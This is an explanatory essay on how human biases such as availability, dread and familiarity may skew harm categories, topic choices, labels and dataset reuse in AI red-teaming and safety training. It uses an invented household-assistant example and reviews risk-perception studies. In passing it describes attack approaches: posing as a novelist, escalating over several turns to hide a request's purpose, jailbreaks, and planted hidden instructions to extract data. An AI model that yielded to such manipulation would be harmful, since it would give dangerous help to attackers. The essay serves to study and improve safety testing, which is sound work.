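# Psychological bias in the choice of harms for AI red-teaming and safety data

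## How people's choices shape red-teaming and safety data

Red-teaming means trying to make an AI system behave harmfully in order to find its faults. The term comes from the US military, which during the Cold War had some of its own forces play the Soviet enemy in war games. Computer-security teams later borrowed it for staged break-ins, as Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) recount in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*. To test a language model, a person called a red-teamer usually holds a conversation with it, writing prompts until the model explains how to commit a crime, insults somebody or gives dangerous advice, or until time runs out.

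A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, defined red-teaming as organised testing to find "flaws and vulnerabilities" in an AI system. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, objected that this broad wording leaves open which flaws to look for, who should look, and what should happen to the results. Practice varies accordingly. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists three usual sources of attacks: subject-matter experts, crowdworkers, and automated red-teaming, where a model or a search algorithm writes the prompts.

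The next step is annotation, in which people called annotators label prompts or responses, for example as harmful or harmless. Software now does much of this work, using criteria that people wrote. Organisers usually group tests into harm categories, such as fraud or self-harm, and the full list of categories is called the taxonomy. Prompts, responses and labels together make up safety training data, which developers use to train a model to respond more safely.

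### From a harmful response to training data

Suppose a company is about to release a chat assistant for household questions about medicines, bills, repairs and official letters. It hires twenty red-teamers, and each holds fifty conversations with the assistant, 1,000 in all. One red-teamer writes that her father takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks whether he can have ibuprofen for a sore knee. The assistant wrongly replies that this is fine. Taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding.

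According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), outside testers who find a failure commonly record the prompt and response, a category, a risk level, and notes on how they chose that level. OpenAI staff then check the example against the company's policies. If no policy applies, they have to decide whether to write one or change what they want the model to do, so a harm that nobody foresaw needs an extra decision before anyone acts on it.

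The example can then be used in training in several ways. The simplest is for an expert to write a correct answer, which the developer trains the model to imitate. In another method, which Anthropic used on the attacks described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), the assistant produces two answers and a person marks the more harmful one. A second model, the preference model, learns to score answers from many such pairs, which are its only definition of harm. The developer then trains the assistant to produce answers that score well.

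Newer schemes automate the collection. In *ReSI* (2026), a method for repeated rounds of safety training, attack programs draw requests from a pool and turn them into attacks on the current model. The method keeps the attacks that drew an unsafe response and uses them to guide the next round of training. People still decide what goes into the pool and what counts as unsafe. If the pool holds nothing about drug interactions, the warfarin failure is unlikely to turn up until someone adds such a request.

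The same failure can also become an item in a benchmark, a fixed set of tests that developers run on one model after another. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI built on red-teamers' prompts when it tested the image generator DALL-E 3. A language model wrote more prompts modelled on them, and a classifier checked whether the system refused or sufficiently rewrote the ones that broke policy. A language model could similarly turn the ibuprofen question into fifty questions, each about a different pair of drugs.

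Large developers now use both routes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained the model against an automated red-teaming agent and retested it on jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's refusals) from earlier testing periods. OpenAI took half the prompts for its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker model it had not used to generate training data, to see whether the resistance carried over to attacks from a different source. People still chose the subjects of the fixed tests, which were biological risks, violence and cybersecurity.

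### Five points of choice

In the household exercise, people make choices at five points. The organiser writes the taxonomy and the instructions, each red-teamer picks a topic and then an approach, an annotator labels the result, and later teams reuse the data.

The organiser and two colleagues make the first choice, settling on five harm categories: weapons and explosives, hate speech, self-harm, fraud, and wrong advice about medicines. Nobody brings up wrong advice about debts and state benefits, although a user who misses an appeal deadline because the assistant gave the wrong date may lose months of income. That particular group could easily overlook this harm. Ahmad and colleagues note that a developer's internal teams generally make the first decisions about what to test, since they know the model best, and that outside experts then refine or widen the list. Gillespie and colleagues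 worry about starting with internal teams because, in the early years of social media, platforms relied on their own engineers to spot harmful content and often underestimated what women and minorities faced.

The instructions given to testers matter as much as the list. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the organiser to a bank that hires people to break into its own vault. A bank that fears burglars gives them lockpicks and rope, while one that fears a smooth talker gives them personnel files. Each kit makes one kind of test possible and hinders the other. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods and sorted the differences between their instructions under thirteen headings, including length, worked examples, definitions of harm and how narrowly the text names a risk. Some organisers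 ask only for bad behaviour of any kind, while others name a single risk area and list its subcategories. The paper calls coverage "a design decision rather than a discovery". In the household exercise, leaving out debts means there are no tests on debts, and therefore no training examples or benchmark items. The final report then shows no failures under that heading, which a reader could easily mistake for good news about the model.

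Next, a red-teamer has to pick a topic. The instructions tell her to use her imagination within the five categories, and she has fifty conversations to fill. Pipe bombs and racial slurs come to mind at once. Drug interactions might not, unless somebody in her family takes warfarin. If the twenty red-teamers together have 300 conversations about weapons and 100 about medicines, the preference model will learn from three times as many comparisons about weapons as about medicines, and its scores for medical answers will be based on little data. The benchmark will have the same imbalance if the company draws its items from the same conversations.

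After choosing medicines, she still has to choose an approach. She could ask directly for a lethal dose, or pose as a novelist who needs one for a plot. She could also start with harmless questions and lead up to the real one over six turns. Practitioners told Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, that a request a model refuses outright may succeed once a longer conversation hides its purpose. Or she could write as a worried daughter with no bad intent. CSET's examples include both attackers who plant hidden instructions to extract company data and ordinary people without legal training who act on a chatbot's false legal advice.

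A red-teamer who imagines only malicious users will fill the medicines category with poisoners. The summary will list 100 tests on medicines, but the warfarin failure will remain. This choice also affects the remedy, because conversations with poisoners yield examples of when to refuse, whereas the daughter needs an accurate answer. Training on those examples can make a model much better at refusing without improving its knowledge of pharmacology.

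Once the conversations are over, annotators judge whether each attack succeeded, which can be hard. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is asked for fake news and writes an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla, adding that it is false. A program that searches for refusal phrases finds none and counts a successful attack, but a human annotator may judge that the joke could not plausibly hurt anyone. The annotator has to consider both whether the model did as it was told and whether its output could do damage. The paper's labelling rule weighs these differently by subject. Steps for making a weapon or hacking a computer count as a successful attack whether or not they would work, while fake news counts only if it could plausibly do harm.

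Annotators' knowledge also affects their labels. Wan and colleagues point out that someone with programming experience can judge whether a piece of code would run, yet may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. Similarly, an annotator with no medical training might label the ibuprofen answer harmless because it is polite and confident, and it would then drop out of the list of failures. The damage can be worse when annotators compare two answers. If one reassures the daughter and the other warns of internal bleeding and death, and he marks the warning as more harmful, the developer will be training the assistant to reassure.

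A year later, another company, which is building a tutor for schools, downloads the 1,000 conversations because they are free and let it compare its results with published ones. Reuse of this kind is common. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 53 used an existing taxonomy, four proposed their own, and 19 used none. The school company inherits the five categories and the labels. It also inherits a dataset with nothing on debts and nothing specific to children, who were not considered in the household exercise. If the company trains on some of the conversations and tests on the rest, the score can look excellent because the training and test sets have the same gaps.

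### Coverage, skew and blind spots

Coverage is how much of the range of possible harms a set of tests reaches, so it depends on who drew up the range. The household exercise covered all five categories in its own taxonomy. If the taxonomy had also included a category for debts and benefits, the exercise would have covered five of six. Coverage might fall again if the medicines category were split into deliberate poisoning and honest mistakes.

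Coverage does not measure whether the effort went to the right places. Checking that requires a reference distribution, which is the mix of harms to compare the tests against. Suppose the company ran a small pilot with real customers, and its staff later sorted 400 risky conversations by the harm a bad answer would have done. The figures below are invented, like the rest of the exercise.

| Harm category | Share of tests | Share of risky pilot conversations | Skew, in percentage points | Failure rate in tests |
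|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and explosives | 30% | 1% | +29 | 2% |
| Hate speech | 25% | 4% | +21 | 4% |
| Self-harm | 15% | 10% | +5 | 6% |
| Fraud | 20% | 25% | −5 | 10% |
| Wrong advice about medicines | 10% | 30% | −20 | 20% |
| Wrong advice about debts and benefits | 0% | 30% | −30 | unknown |

Skew is the difference between the mix of harms tested and a stated reference distribution. A blind spot is a harm that matters under the reference distribution but that red-teamers rarely or never test. Debts and benefits are clearly blind spots. Medicines as a whole had 100 tests and may not be one, but questions like the worried daughter's could be a blind spot within that category that a table at this level of detail would not show.

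Red-teaming reports usually give an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge counts as having worked, and skew in the choice of tests can change it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat this rate as an estimate for a "goal distribution", a stated population of harmful requests that the test prompts represent. On their account, the rate means little until someone has specified that population. In the household exercise, the reported rate is the sum of each category's share of the tests times its failure rate: 0.6 + 1.0 + 0.9 + 2.0 + 2.0, or 6.5%. With the pilot's shares instead, the five tested categories alone contribute about 9.3%. Debts and benefits make up 30% of the pilot, and nobody has measured their failure rate, so even if the measured rates held exactly for real customers, the true figure could be anywhere between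 9.3% and 39.3%. Another 10,000 conversations with the same mix would make the 6.5% more precise but would not narrow that range.

All of this depends on the choice of reference. One working set of bomb instructions might do more damage than thousands of wrong dates, and a company that weighted harms by severity could find its 30% on weapons about right, or too low. OpenAI has measured against more than one mix. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, it took anonymised conversations broadly representative of recent traffic, had the new model generate a new final reply to each, and used the results to estimate rates of safety-relevant behaviour. The production benchmarks in the GPT-6 Astra card, by contrast, use difficult cases that earlier models had handled badly, and the company warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Both approaches are sensible, and a test meant to find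 faults has good reason to concentrate on hard cases, provided that nobody treats its mix as representative of ordinary use.

A skew in the data is not by itself a sign of psychological bias. The organiser may have wanted it, a regulator may have asked for it, or the pay scheme may have rewarded the quickest attacks.

The household exercise leans toward bombs and slurs by design, but real exercises might err in no particular direction. Hiring more people would then be a fairly cheap fix, because one person will often cover what another omits. If most people share the same errors, however, a larger team would repeat them. Psychologists have proposed tendencies that could produce shared errors, including availability (judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind) and dread (the feeling that a hazard is uncontrollable, catastrophic or fatal). Either could plausibly lead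 organisers, red-teamers and annotators to pay more attention to explosives than to a missed appeal deadline. Someone planning an exercise needs to know whether people's choices of harms do err in a predictable direction, and whether a different procedure for listing, assigning, labelling and checking harms can correct the error.

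## What risk-perception research predicts, and which findings hold up

Psychologists who study how people misjudge hazards have mostly asked about causes of death, because they can check each guess against official statistics. Nobody has comparable statistics for the harms of chat assistants. The research may still help in planning something like the household exercise if it applies to choosing tests as well as to guessing death tolls, and if its findings are sound, although one of the best known has not replicated well.

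Much of this work builds on the idea of availability, which Tversky and Kahneman proposed in *Availability* (1973). People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works because common things are easier to remember than rare ones, but it goes wrong when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them, presumably because words like "kitchen" are much easier to search for in memory than words like "ask". In a variant of the study, offering money for accuracy made no difference.

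In another of their experiments, people heard a recording of 39 names, 19 of them belonging to very famous people of one sex and 20 to less famous people of the other. Of the 99 listeners asked which sex appeared more often, 80 wrongly chose the one with the more famous names. Other listeners wrote down every name they could remember, and on average they recalled 12.3 of the very famous names and 8.4 of the less famous ones. Red-teaming is more like this recall task than the judging task, because a red-teamer with fifty conversations to fill has to come up with topics. If she thinks of 65% of the famous harms and 42% of the obscure ones, the same rates at which listeners recalled names, her tests will be skewed toward the famous ones even if she has no opinion about which harms are more common.

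### Forty-one causes of death

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, applied the idea to real dangers. They used 41 causes of death, from smallpox, which no longer killed anyone in the US, to heart disease. In one experiment, 111 college students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, compared 106 pairs of causes, picking the one they thought killed more Americans and estimating how many times more. In another, 74 people estimated how many people each cause killed a year. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told some that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year and the others that electrocution killed 1,000.

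The students picked the deadlier cause 71% of the time and the League members 77%, and both groups were usually right when one cause killed at least twice as many people as the other. But some mistakes were very large. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students chose stroke. Their average estimate was that motor vehicle accidents killed about 350 times as many people as diabetes, when the true ratio was 1.4.

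Lichtenstein and colleagues separated two kinds of error. The primary bias was that people guessed too high for rare causes and too low for common ones, so a curve fitted through their estimates rises much less steeply than the true figures. The secondary bias was how far the estimate for a particular cause lay above or below that curve. The last column of the table below gives the secondary bias as a ratio, for the people who had heard the motor vehicle figure. A value of 2 means their estimate was twice what the curve predicts for a cause that common.

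| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate | Estimate divided by the curve's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 1.8 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 0.3 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 1.8 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 0.7 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 2.1 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0.3 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 0.5 |
| All cancer | 328,000 | 47,523 | 1.7 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 0.5 |

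The well-known conclusion that people overestimate dramatic causes of death comes from that last column and concerns relative error. People estimated less than half the true number of homicides, which counts as an overestimate only because they underestimated deaths from diabetes and stroke by much more. Lightning does not fit the pattern, although it is a very dramatic cause of death.

The researchers suspected that news coverage was shaping people's estimates. They checked 184 days of their local newspaper and found no mention of 19 of the 41 causes of death, including diabetes and breast cancer. The newspaper reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides, which were more common. The causes that people overestimated relative to the curve also tended to be the ones it reported most. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) described similar results from two newspapers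 on opposite coasts, but they warned that editors might instead be printing what readers already care about.

Warning people about the bias did not help. Lichtenstein and colleagues told 30 students that people tend to overestimate memorable and much-publicised causes of death, and asked them to correct for this, but they did no better than students who received no warning. In a second attempt, the researchers showed people earlier wrong answers and asked for better ones. People who also got an explanation of the bias improved on 54% of the answers, compared with 52% for those who did not.

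Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. In follow-up work that Slovic and colleagues describe, 30% of participants wrongly gave odds of more than 50 to 1 that homicide is more common than suicide. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time. An organiser's certainty that a list of harms is complete is therefore weak evidence that nothing is missing.

### What the replications found

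Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) never ran a statistical test of the difference between dramatic and quiet causes of death, though textbooks cited their results for decades as proof that the news distorts people's sense of danger. They looked at which causes lay furthest from the curve and noticed that the ones above it seemed sensational. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, tested the difference on the original data and searched 816 articles for replications. Two studies had collected both estimates and a measure of media coverage for the same causes, one with 45 people in Germany and one with 85 in Switzerland.

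Pachur ranked the 41 causes of death from rarest to most common and gave each a score from 0 to 1, calculated as (r − 1)/(N − 1), where r is the rank and N is the number of causes. Pachur then scored media coverage and people's estimates the same way. A cause that ranks 11th by actual deaths and 21st by coverage scores 0.25 and 0.50, so its media distortion is +0.25. The question is whether these distortions are larger for dramatic causes than for quiet ones, after allowing for how common each cause is.

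Media coverage clearly overrepresented dramatic causes of death relative to quiet ones. Across the three datasets, dramatic causes ranked about 0.26 higher than quiet ones relative to their true place, or roughly ten places in a list of 41. In people's estimates the difference was 0.03, little more than one place, and the 95% interval included zero. Pachur also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a model with an effect of drama and a model without one. The Bayes factor was about 2,400 to 1 in favour of an effect for media coverage, but about 7 to 1 against for people's estimates. For estimates in the original American data alone, it was 8 to 1 in favour, but in the German and Swiss data it was between 4 and 5 to 1 against.

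All three studies also asked participants about deaths among people they knew. Causes that ranked higher among those deaths also ranked higher in participants' estimates, even after controlling for true frequency. Across the three datasets, media coverage did not reliably help predict the estimates beyond these two factors. Pachur suggests that people discount the news because they know it is a poor sample, and rely on friends and relatives instead. That would be sensible, since deaths among people they knew matched the true ranking of causes somewhat better than media coverage did.

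This explanation is plausible but not settled. *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* (Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser, 2005), the source of the German data, compared four accounts of how people make such estimates. Two did best and were almost impossible to tell apart. In one, people count the cases they can recall among family, friends and acquaintances. In the other, they remember roughly how often things happen, but their estimates shift toward the middle of the range. Hertwig and colleagues also point out that most earlier researchers had used availability to explain errors after the fact, without deriving testable predictions from it.

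The rank method also has a drawback, because it ignores errors that leave the order unchanged. If three hazards kill 10, 1,000 and 100,000 people, someone who guesses 900, 1,000 and 1,100 gets a perfect score. Pachur acknowledges this, but replies that the method was sensitive enough to find an effect in the original data. That effect is weaker evidence than it seems, because Pachur sorted causes into dramatic and quiet using remarks by the original research team, some of which called causes "sensational" just after noting that people had overestimated them. The classification was therefore bound to fit the original data fairly well. To guard against this, Pachur had 250 new people rate how dramatic each cause is, and reached the same conclusions with their ratings.

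A more serious qualification appears in an appendix, where Pachur added eight datasets that had estimates but no media measure. The result then became less clear. With the two-way classification, the interval for the effect still just included zero. With the drama ratings, there was a small effect whose interval excluded zero, although the Bayes factors were inconclusive. The paper's subtitle, "Biased media, but unbiased minds", is therefore a little too strong, since people may well overestimate dramatic causes slightly. But even the top of the interval for the two-way classification amounts to only about four places out of 41, much less than the distortion in the news.

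For the household exercise, the source of people's examples matters more than the average size of the error. If all twenty red-teamers drew their examples from the same headlines, they would tend to have the same gaps, whereas drawing on separate circles of friends and relatives would give them different ones. The replications lend some support to the second, more hopeful possibility. However, a team of engineers who all went to the same universities could still share a circle, and perhaps none of them has ever claimed a state benefit.

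### Dread and the unknown

Researchers who use the psychometric approach ask people how risky a hazard feels and which of its qualities, besides how common it is, make it feel that way. In a 1978 survey, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people in Oregon to judge 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Participants also rated each one on nine seven-point scales, including whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether it kills many at once, and whether science understands it.

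Many of the nine scales were correlated, so two factors could summarise them. The first, dread, is the gut-level sense that a hazard is uncontrollable and deadly. The second, unknown risk, is high for hazards that are new, slow to take effect and poorly understood by scientists or by the people exposed. Dread has proved the better predictor of how risky people say a hazard is.

The main pattern has lasted. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the survey online in 2013 with 75 Americans. Their ranking of the risks correlated at 0.83 with the 1978 ranking, and the same two factors emerged, though dread counted for more than before. Nuclear power and medical X-rays illustrate how the factors work. Both expose people to radiation, but participants rated nuclear power 5.3 out of 7 for dread and X-rays 2.5, and gave them overall risk scores of 64 and 20.

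These are averages from a small sample, and individuals disagreed considerably. Their risk rankings scored 0.37 on a measure of agreement from 0 to 1. Dread is also hard to separate from severity. Across the 30 hazards, dread ratings correlated at 0.75 with ratings of how likely a mishap is to be fatal, so a person who appears to be responding to a gut feeling may be thinking about how deadly a mishap would be.

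The finding from the original survey that is most relevant to deciding what to do about a risk did not replicate. Participants said how much safer each activity would have to be before they found it acceptable. In 1978, the riskier people thought an activity was, the safer they wanted it made. By 2013 that relationship had almost vanished. People rated handguns the riskiest item on the list, well above motor vehicles, but on average they found the current risk from handguns about acceptable and wanted motor vehicles to be five to eight times safer. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest possible reasons but do not settle on one. Someone who thinks a harm is dreadful may not think more should be done about it, so a high dread rating is not a substitute for deciding whether to test for that harm.

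Familiarity can make people more or less concerned about a hazard. A familiar hazard comes to mind easily, which should make it seem common and put it near the top of a list of harms. But familiarity can also make a hazard less frightening. Hertwig and colleagues quote a Scottish medical officer who complained in 1882 that the public took measles and whooping cough lightly, though they were among the deadliest diseases of the time. "Their very frequency makes them less dreaded," he wrote. Slovic and colleagues similarly describe bad drivers who speed and tailgate on trip after trip without an accident and take this as proof of their skill. This effect is only a tendency, since people rate smoking and handguns as very risky even though both are old and familiar.

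In a red-teaming exercise, the two effects could appear at different stages. If the organiser asks for everyday things that a household assistant might get wrong, people could well mention official letters early, since most have had one that confused them. If she then asks the same people to score each harm for seriousness, they may score letters lowest, since everyone has muddled through one. An organiser who keeps only the highest-scoring harms would lose a category that her team had thought of easily.

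### Is dread a mistake?

If the red-teamers spend far more time on explosives than the number of likely victims would justify, whether that is an error depends on what dread is. Scholars of risk have debated that question for decades.

Slovic and colleagues argued in 1980 that fear of nuclear power "should not be viewed as irrational". Nobody had enough experience of reactor accidents to calculate the odds with confidence, and experts had been badly wrong before, for instance when they treated enlarged tonsils with radiation. Dread may also reflect reasonable concerns that death tolls omit, such as whether the victims accepted the risk, whether those who bear it also get the benefits, and whether it threatens future generations. Slovic and colleagues still thought that nuclear power was a prime candidate for availability bias, because of its heavy press coverage and its association with nuclear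 war. An engineer who lists the ways that buried waste might leak, to show how unlikely each one is, may only make the audience more frightened.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the opposing case most fully in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. He argues that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and ignore how likely it is, which he calls probability neglect. He says governments that act on such fears will spend heavily on small risks while neglecting larger ones that kill people. He would give more weight to experts and cost-benefit analysis. Dan Kahan, writing with Slovic and others in 2006, replied that this treats a disagreement about values as a mistake about facts. Kahan argued that people's fears tend to follow their view of how society should work, so people who distrust big business worry about pollution, while people who value self-reliance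 worry about gun control. Handing the question to experts does not remove such values from the decision.

Probability neglect is a real danger in red-teaming, because catastrophes are easy to imagine but their likelihood is hard to estimate. But an organiser who looks only at the number of users affected has also made a value judgement, and a questionable one, because a bystander killed by a bomb never agreed to use the assistant. She can partly address both problems by writing down in advance how much extra weight she gives to harms that are catastrophic, irreversible or inflicted on outsiders. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a team that concentrates on explosives is biased or merely disagrees with her. If the team still spends more time on explosives than her weights justify, she has better grounds for suspecting an error.

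### Surveys about AI

Surveys that ask about AI directly are newer and less detailed. In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Philipp Brauner and colleagues asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 AI scenarios. The experts rated the scenarios as more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. In forming an overall opinion, the public gave risks about half as much weight as benefits, and the experts gave them about a third as much.

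This is a reason to be careful about letting developers alone decide whether a product needs testing, but it is weaker evidence about which harms they would overlook. If experts rated every risk 20% lower than the public did, the two groups would still rank the risks in the same order and might divide a thousand test conversations the same way. Skew depends on how the gap between the groups varies from harm to harm, which an average across 71 scenarios hides.

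In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three survey experiments on a different worry, that talk of AI wiping out humanity distracts people from harms that are already happening. The participants, 10,800 in total, read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, a source of immediate harm or a benefit. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants remained more worried about the immediate harms throughout.

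That is good evidence that alarming stories do not simply displace other worries. But the experiments measured concern, and a person can worry about two things at once. Alarming stories could still displace tests of other harms, because the number of tests is limited. A red-teamer with fifty conversations who uses thirty on catastrophic weapons has twenty left for everything else.

### Predictions for red-teaming

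Throughout this literature, participants estimated how common a hazard was or rated how risky it felt, while a red-teamer chooses what to test and may have good reasons to pick something rare. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) describes the purpose of the research as helping officials anticipate how the public will respond to hazards, which is a different problem from choosing what to test. Even two questions about the same quantity can produce very different answers. Slovic and colleagues report that when people estimated directly how many of every 100,000 influenza patients die, the average answer was 393. Others were told that 80 million people catch influenza in a normal year and estimated the total number of deaths. Their average answer was 4,800, or 6 per 100,000.

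Choosing tests could be more biased than estimating deaths, for two reasons. Participants in the lethal-events studies worked from a printed list, so they could not overlook asthma, whereas a red-teamer without a list can overlook any harm. And if Pachur is right that people discount examples from the news, they presumably do so because they are trying to get a number right. A red-teamer looking for ideas has no such reason to reject a bomb plot she read about that morning. So the weak results for dramatic causes of death do not rule out a strong pull toward dramatic harms in red-teaming, but nobody should assume that pull exists without evidence from red-teaming itself.

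The table lists four separate ways a skew could arise and, for each, a result that would count against it. The first two concern what comes to mind, and the other two concern how people feel about it.

| Influence | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Red-teamers who choose their own topics run the most tests on harms that similar people name first when asked to list harms. Showing everyone a full list reduces the skew. | The order in which people name harms is unrelated to the number of tests, or a full list changes nothing. |
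| Personal experience | Red-teamers run more tests on harms that have affected them or people they know. Teams from different backgrounds leave different gaps. | A red-teamer's experience is unrelated to her topics, or very different teams leave the same gaps. |
| Dread | Of two harms that are equally severe and equally easy to think of, the more dreaded one gets more tests, even when both are on a list. | Dread ratings predict nothing further once the analyst has allowed for severity and ease of recall. |
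| Avoidance | Red-teamers skip subjects that upset them, or end those conversations early. | How upsetting a red-teamer finds a subject is unrelated to whether she skips it or how long she continues. |

Avoidance has the least research behind it. The risk surveys could not have detected it because they required participants to rate every item. Still, someone who has lost a friend to suicide may be unwilling to spend an afternoon trying to get a chatbot to encourage self-harm, however important she thinks the test is. Avoidance would then lead her to run fewer tests on that subject, even though her personal experience would otherwise predict more.

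Opposite influences like these can also cancel out across a team. Suppose ten of the twenty red-teamers in the household exercise find self-harm so alarming that each gives it ten conversations, and the other ten find it so upsetting that they never test it. The team will have run 100 of its 1,000 tests on self-harm, or 10%, the same as self-harm's share of the risky conversations in the pilot. An analyst who looked only at the totals would find no skew and might conclude that feelings had played no part. She would need each red-teamer's record to see the split, which could matter a great deal if those who avoided the topic knew the most about it.

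## Deciding what mix of harms the tests should cover

The size and direction of a skew depend on what the tests are compared with. Compared with the pilot, the team in the household exercise ran 29 percentage points too many tests on weapons. When the same 1,000 conversations are compared with an equal split across the six categories, that excess shrinks to 13 points, and two other categories change sign. Fraud goes from 5 points too few to 3 too many, and self-harm from 5 too many to 2 too few.

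A dataset can be skewed only relative to a population, because representativeness is "a mutual property of a sample and a population" (*Sampling in Software Engineering Research*, 2020). Calling a dataset representative does not specify which population it represents. *Predictive Representativity* (2025), a study of skin-cancer detection, separates three common meanings of the word: the sample has the same proportions as the population, it contains enough of every subgroup (even if that takes deliberate oversampling), or it suits the question at hand. A tester who copied ordinary traffic and another who oversampled rare harms could both correctly call their datasets representative.

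The mix of harms also determines which test results can be compared. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. A company makes the same mistake if it runs two red-teaming exercises with different mixes of harms and reports that failures fell from the first to the second.

An organiser could set the reference distribution in at least five ways: by how often each harm comes up in real use, how often it appears in incident records, how much damage experts expect it to cause, or how much testers would learn from another test of it, or by giving every category an equal share.

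### Counting what happens

A company that wants to know what its customers will encounter would naturally base the mix on how often each harm comes up in real use. This approach also depends less on anyone's imagination, and in the household exercise it revealed that tests on debts were missing. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and recommended weighting results by how common each kind of request is. Their figures come from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, where sexual content made up 5.93% of requests, violence and extremism 0.79%, hate and toxicity 0.14%, and self-harm 0.05%.

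If an organiser divided 1,000 tests among those four categories in the same proportions, sexual content would get about 858 and self-harm seven. That is hard to defend because it gives a request for erotica the same weight as a message from a suicidal teenager. Harms that lie in the answer can also be hard to find in logs. The question about warfarin and ibuprofen looks ordinary, so software that searches for dangerous requests would probably miss it. A company with no users yet also has to borrow someone else's logs.

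Incident records start from harm that somebody has reported, and they often describe how it came about. But *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six filters that a harm must pass to enter a public database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and get it to a person who will report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit its definition of an incident. The effects of these filters multiply, so a harm that is twice as likely as another to pass each one ends up 64 times as well represented.

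Tests are most likely to include sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking people who have the means to complain. A user who misses an appeal deadline because an assistant gave her the wrong date may blame herself or the benefits office and never learn of the assistant's mistake.

Public incident reports can capture very few of the cases in which chatbots handle self-harm badly. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that in about 4 million US conversations in 2025, a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database, one of the main public collections, had 12 matching entries. The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's figures for its own users to every chatbot, but no plausible correction would bring it close to 12. The database also gave a misleading picture of the trend. Matching entries rose sixfold from 2024, while the estimated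 number of bad conversations rose 1.7-fold. Conversations on the subject tripled over the same period, so on those figures chatbots were handling it better than before.

Much of this comes from reliance on the news. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) drew on three public repositories for 1,331 incidents involving children, and warns that all three rely mainly on English-language reporting. It adds that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event to report. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), incident databases also overrepresent large AI companies from English-speaking countries. The reading habits of a few people may matter too. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found that a handful of contributors had each submitted hundreds of reports to the AI Incident Database, and that the most active were its current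 or former editors.

News coverage gives some AI harms much more attention than others. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) studied English-language coverage of AI from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the 16,312 articles that described negative effects, 50.6% covered societal risks such as job losses and political manipulation. Only 8.3% covered content safety, which includes weapons instructions, child abuse material and toxic speech, and 1.9% covered environmental harm. These shares are approximate because a language model did most of the sorting and made a fair number of mistakes, but they are still very different from the mix in the household team's tests.

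Replacing a team's own guesses with incident counts could therefore make its mix of harms worse. In Pachur's data on causes of death, news coverage exaggerated the frequency of dramatic causes far more than people's estimates did. Incident records are more useful for adding a harm to the list than for setting its share of the tests.

### Weighing harms by severity

Expected harm multiplies frequency by severity, so it accounts for how bad a harm is, which neither kind of count does. Suppose that in every 100 million conversations an assistant gives a wrong appeal date 10,000 times, each with a severity of 1, and helps somebody build a lethal weapon once, with a severity of 100,000. The expected harm is 10,000 for the dates and 100,000 for the weapon. If tests are allocated in proportion to expected harm, the weapon gets 91% of them, compared with almost none if they are allocated by frequency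 alone.

| Basis for dividing 1,000 tests | Wrong appeal dates | Help with a lethal weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1,000 | 0 |
| Equal shares | 500 | 500 |
| Expected harm, weapon severity 100,000 | 91 | 909 |
| Expected harm, weapon severity 1,000 | 909 | 91 |

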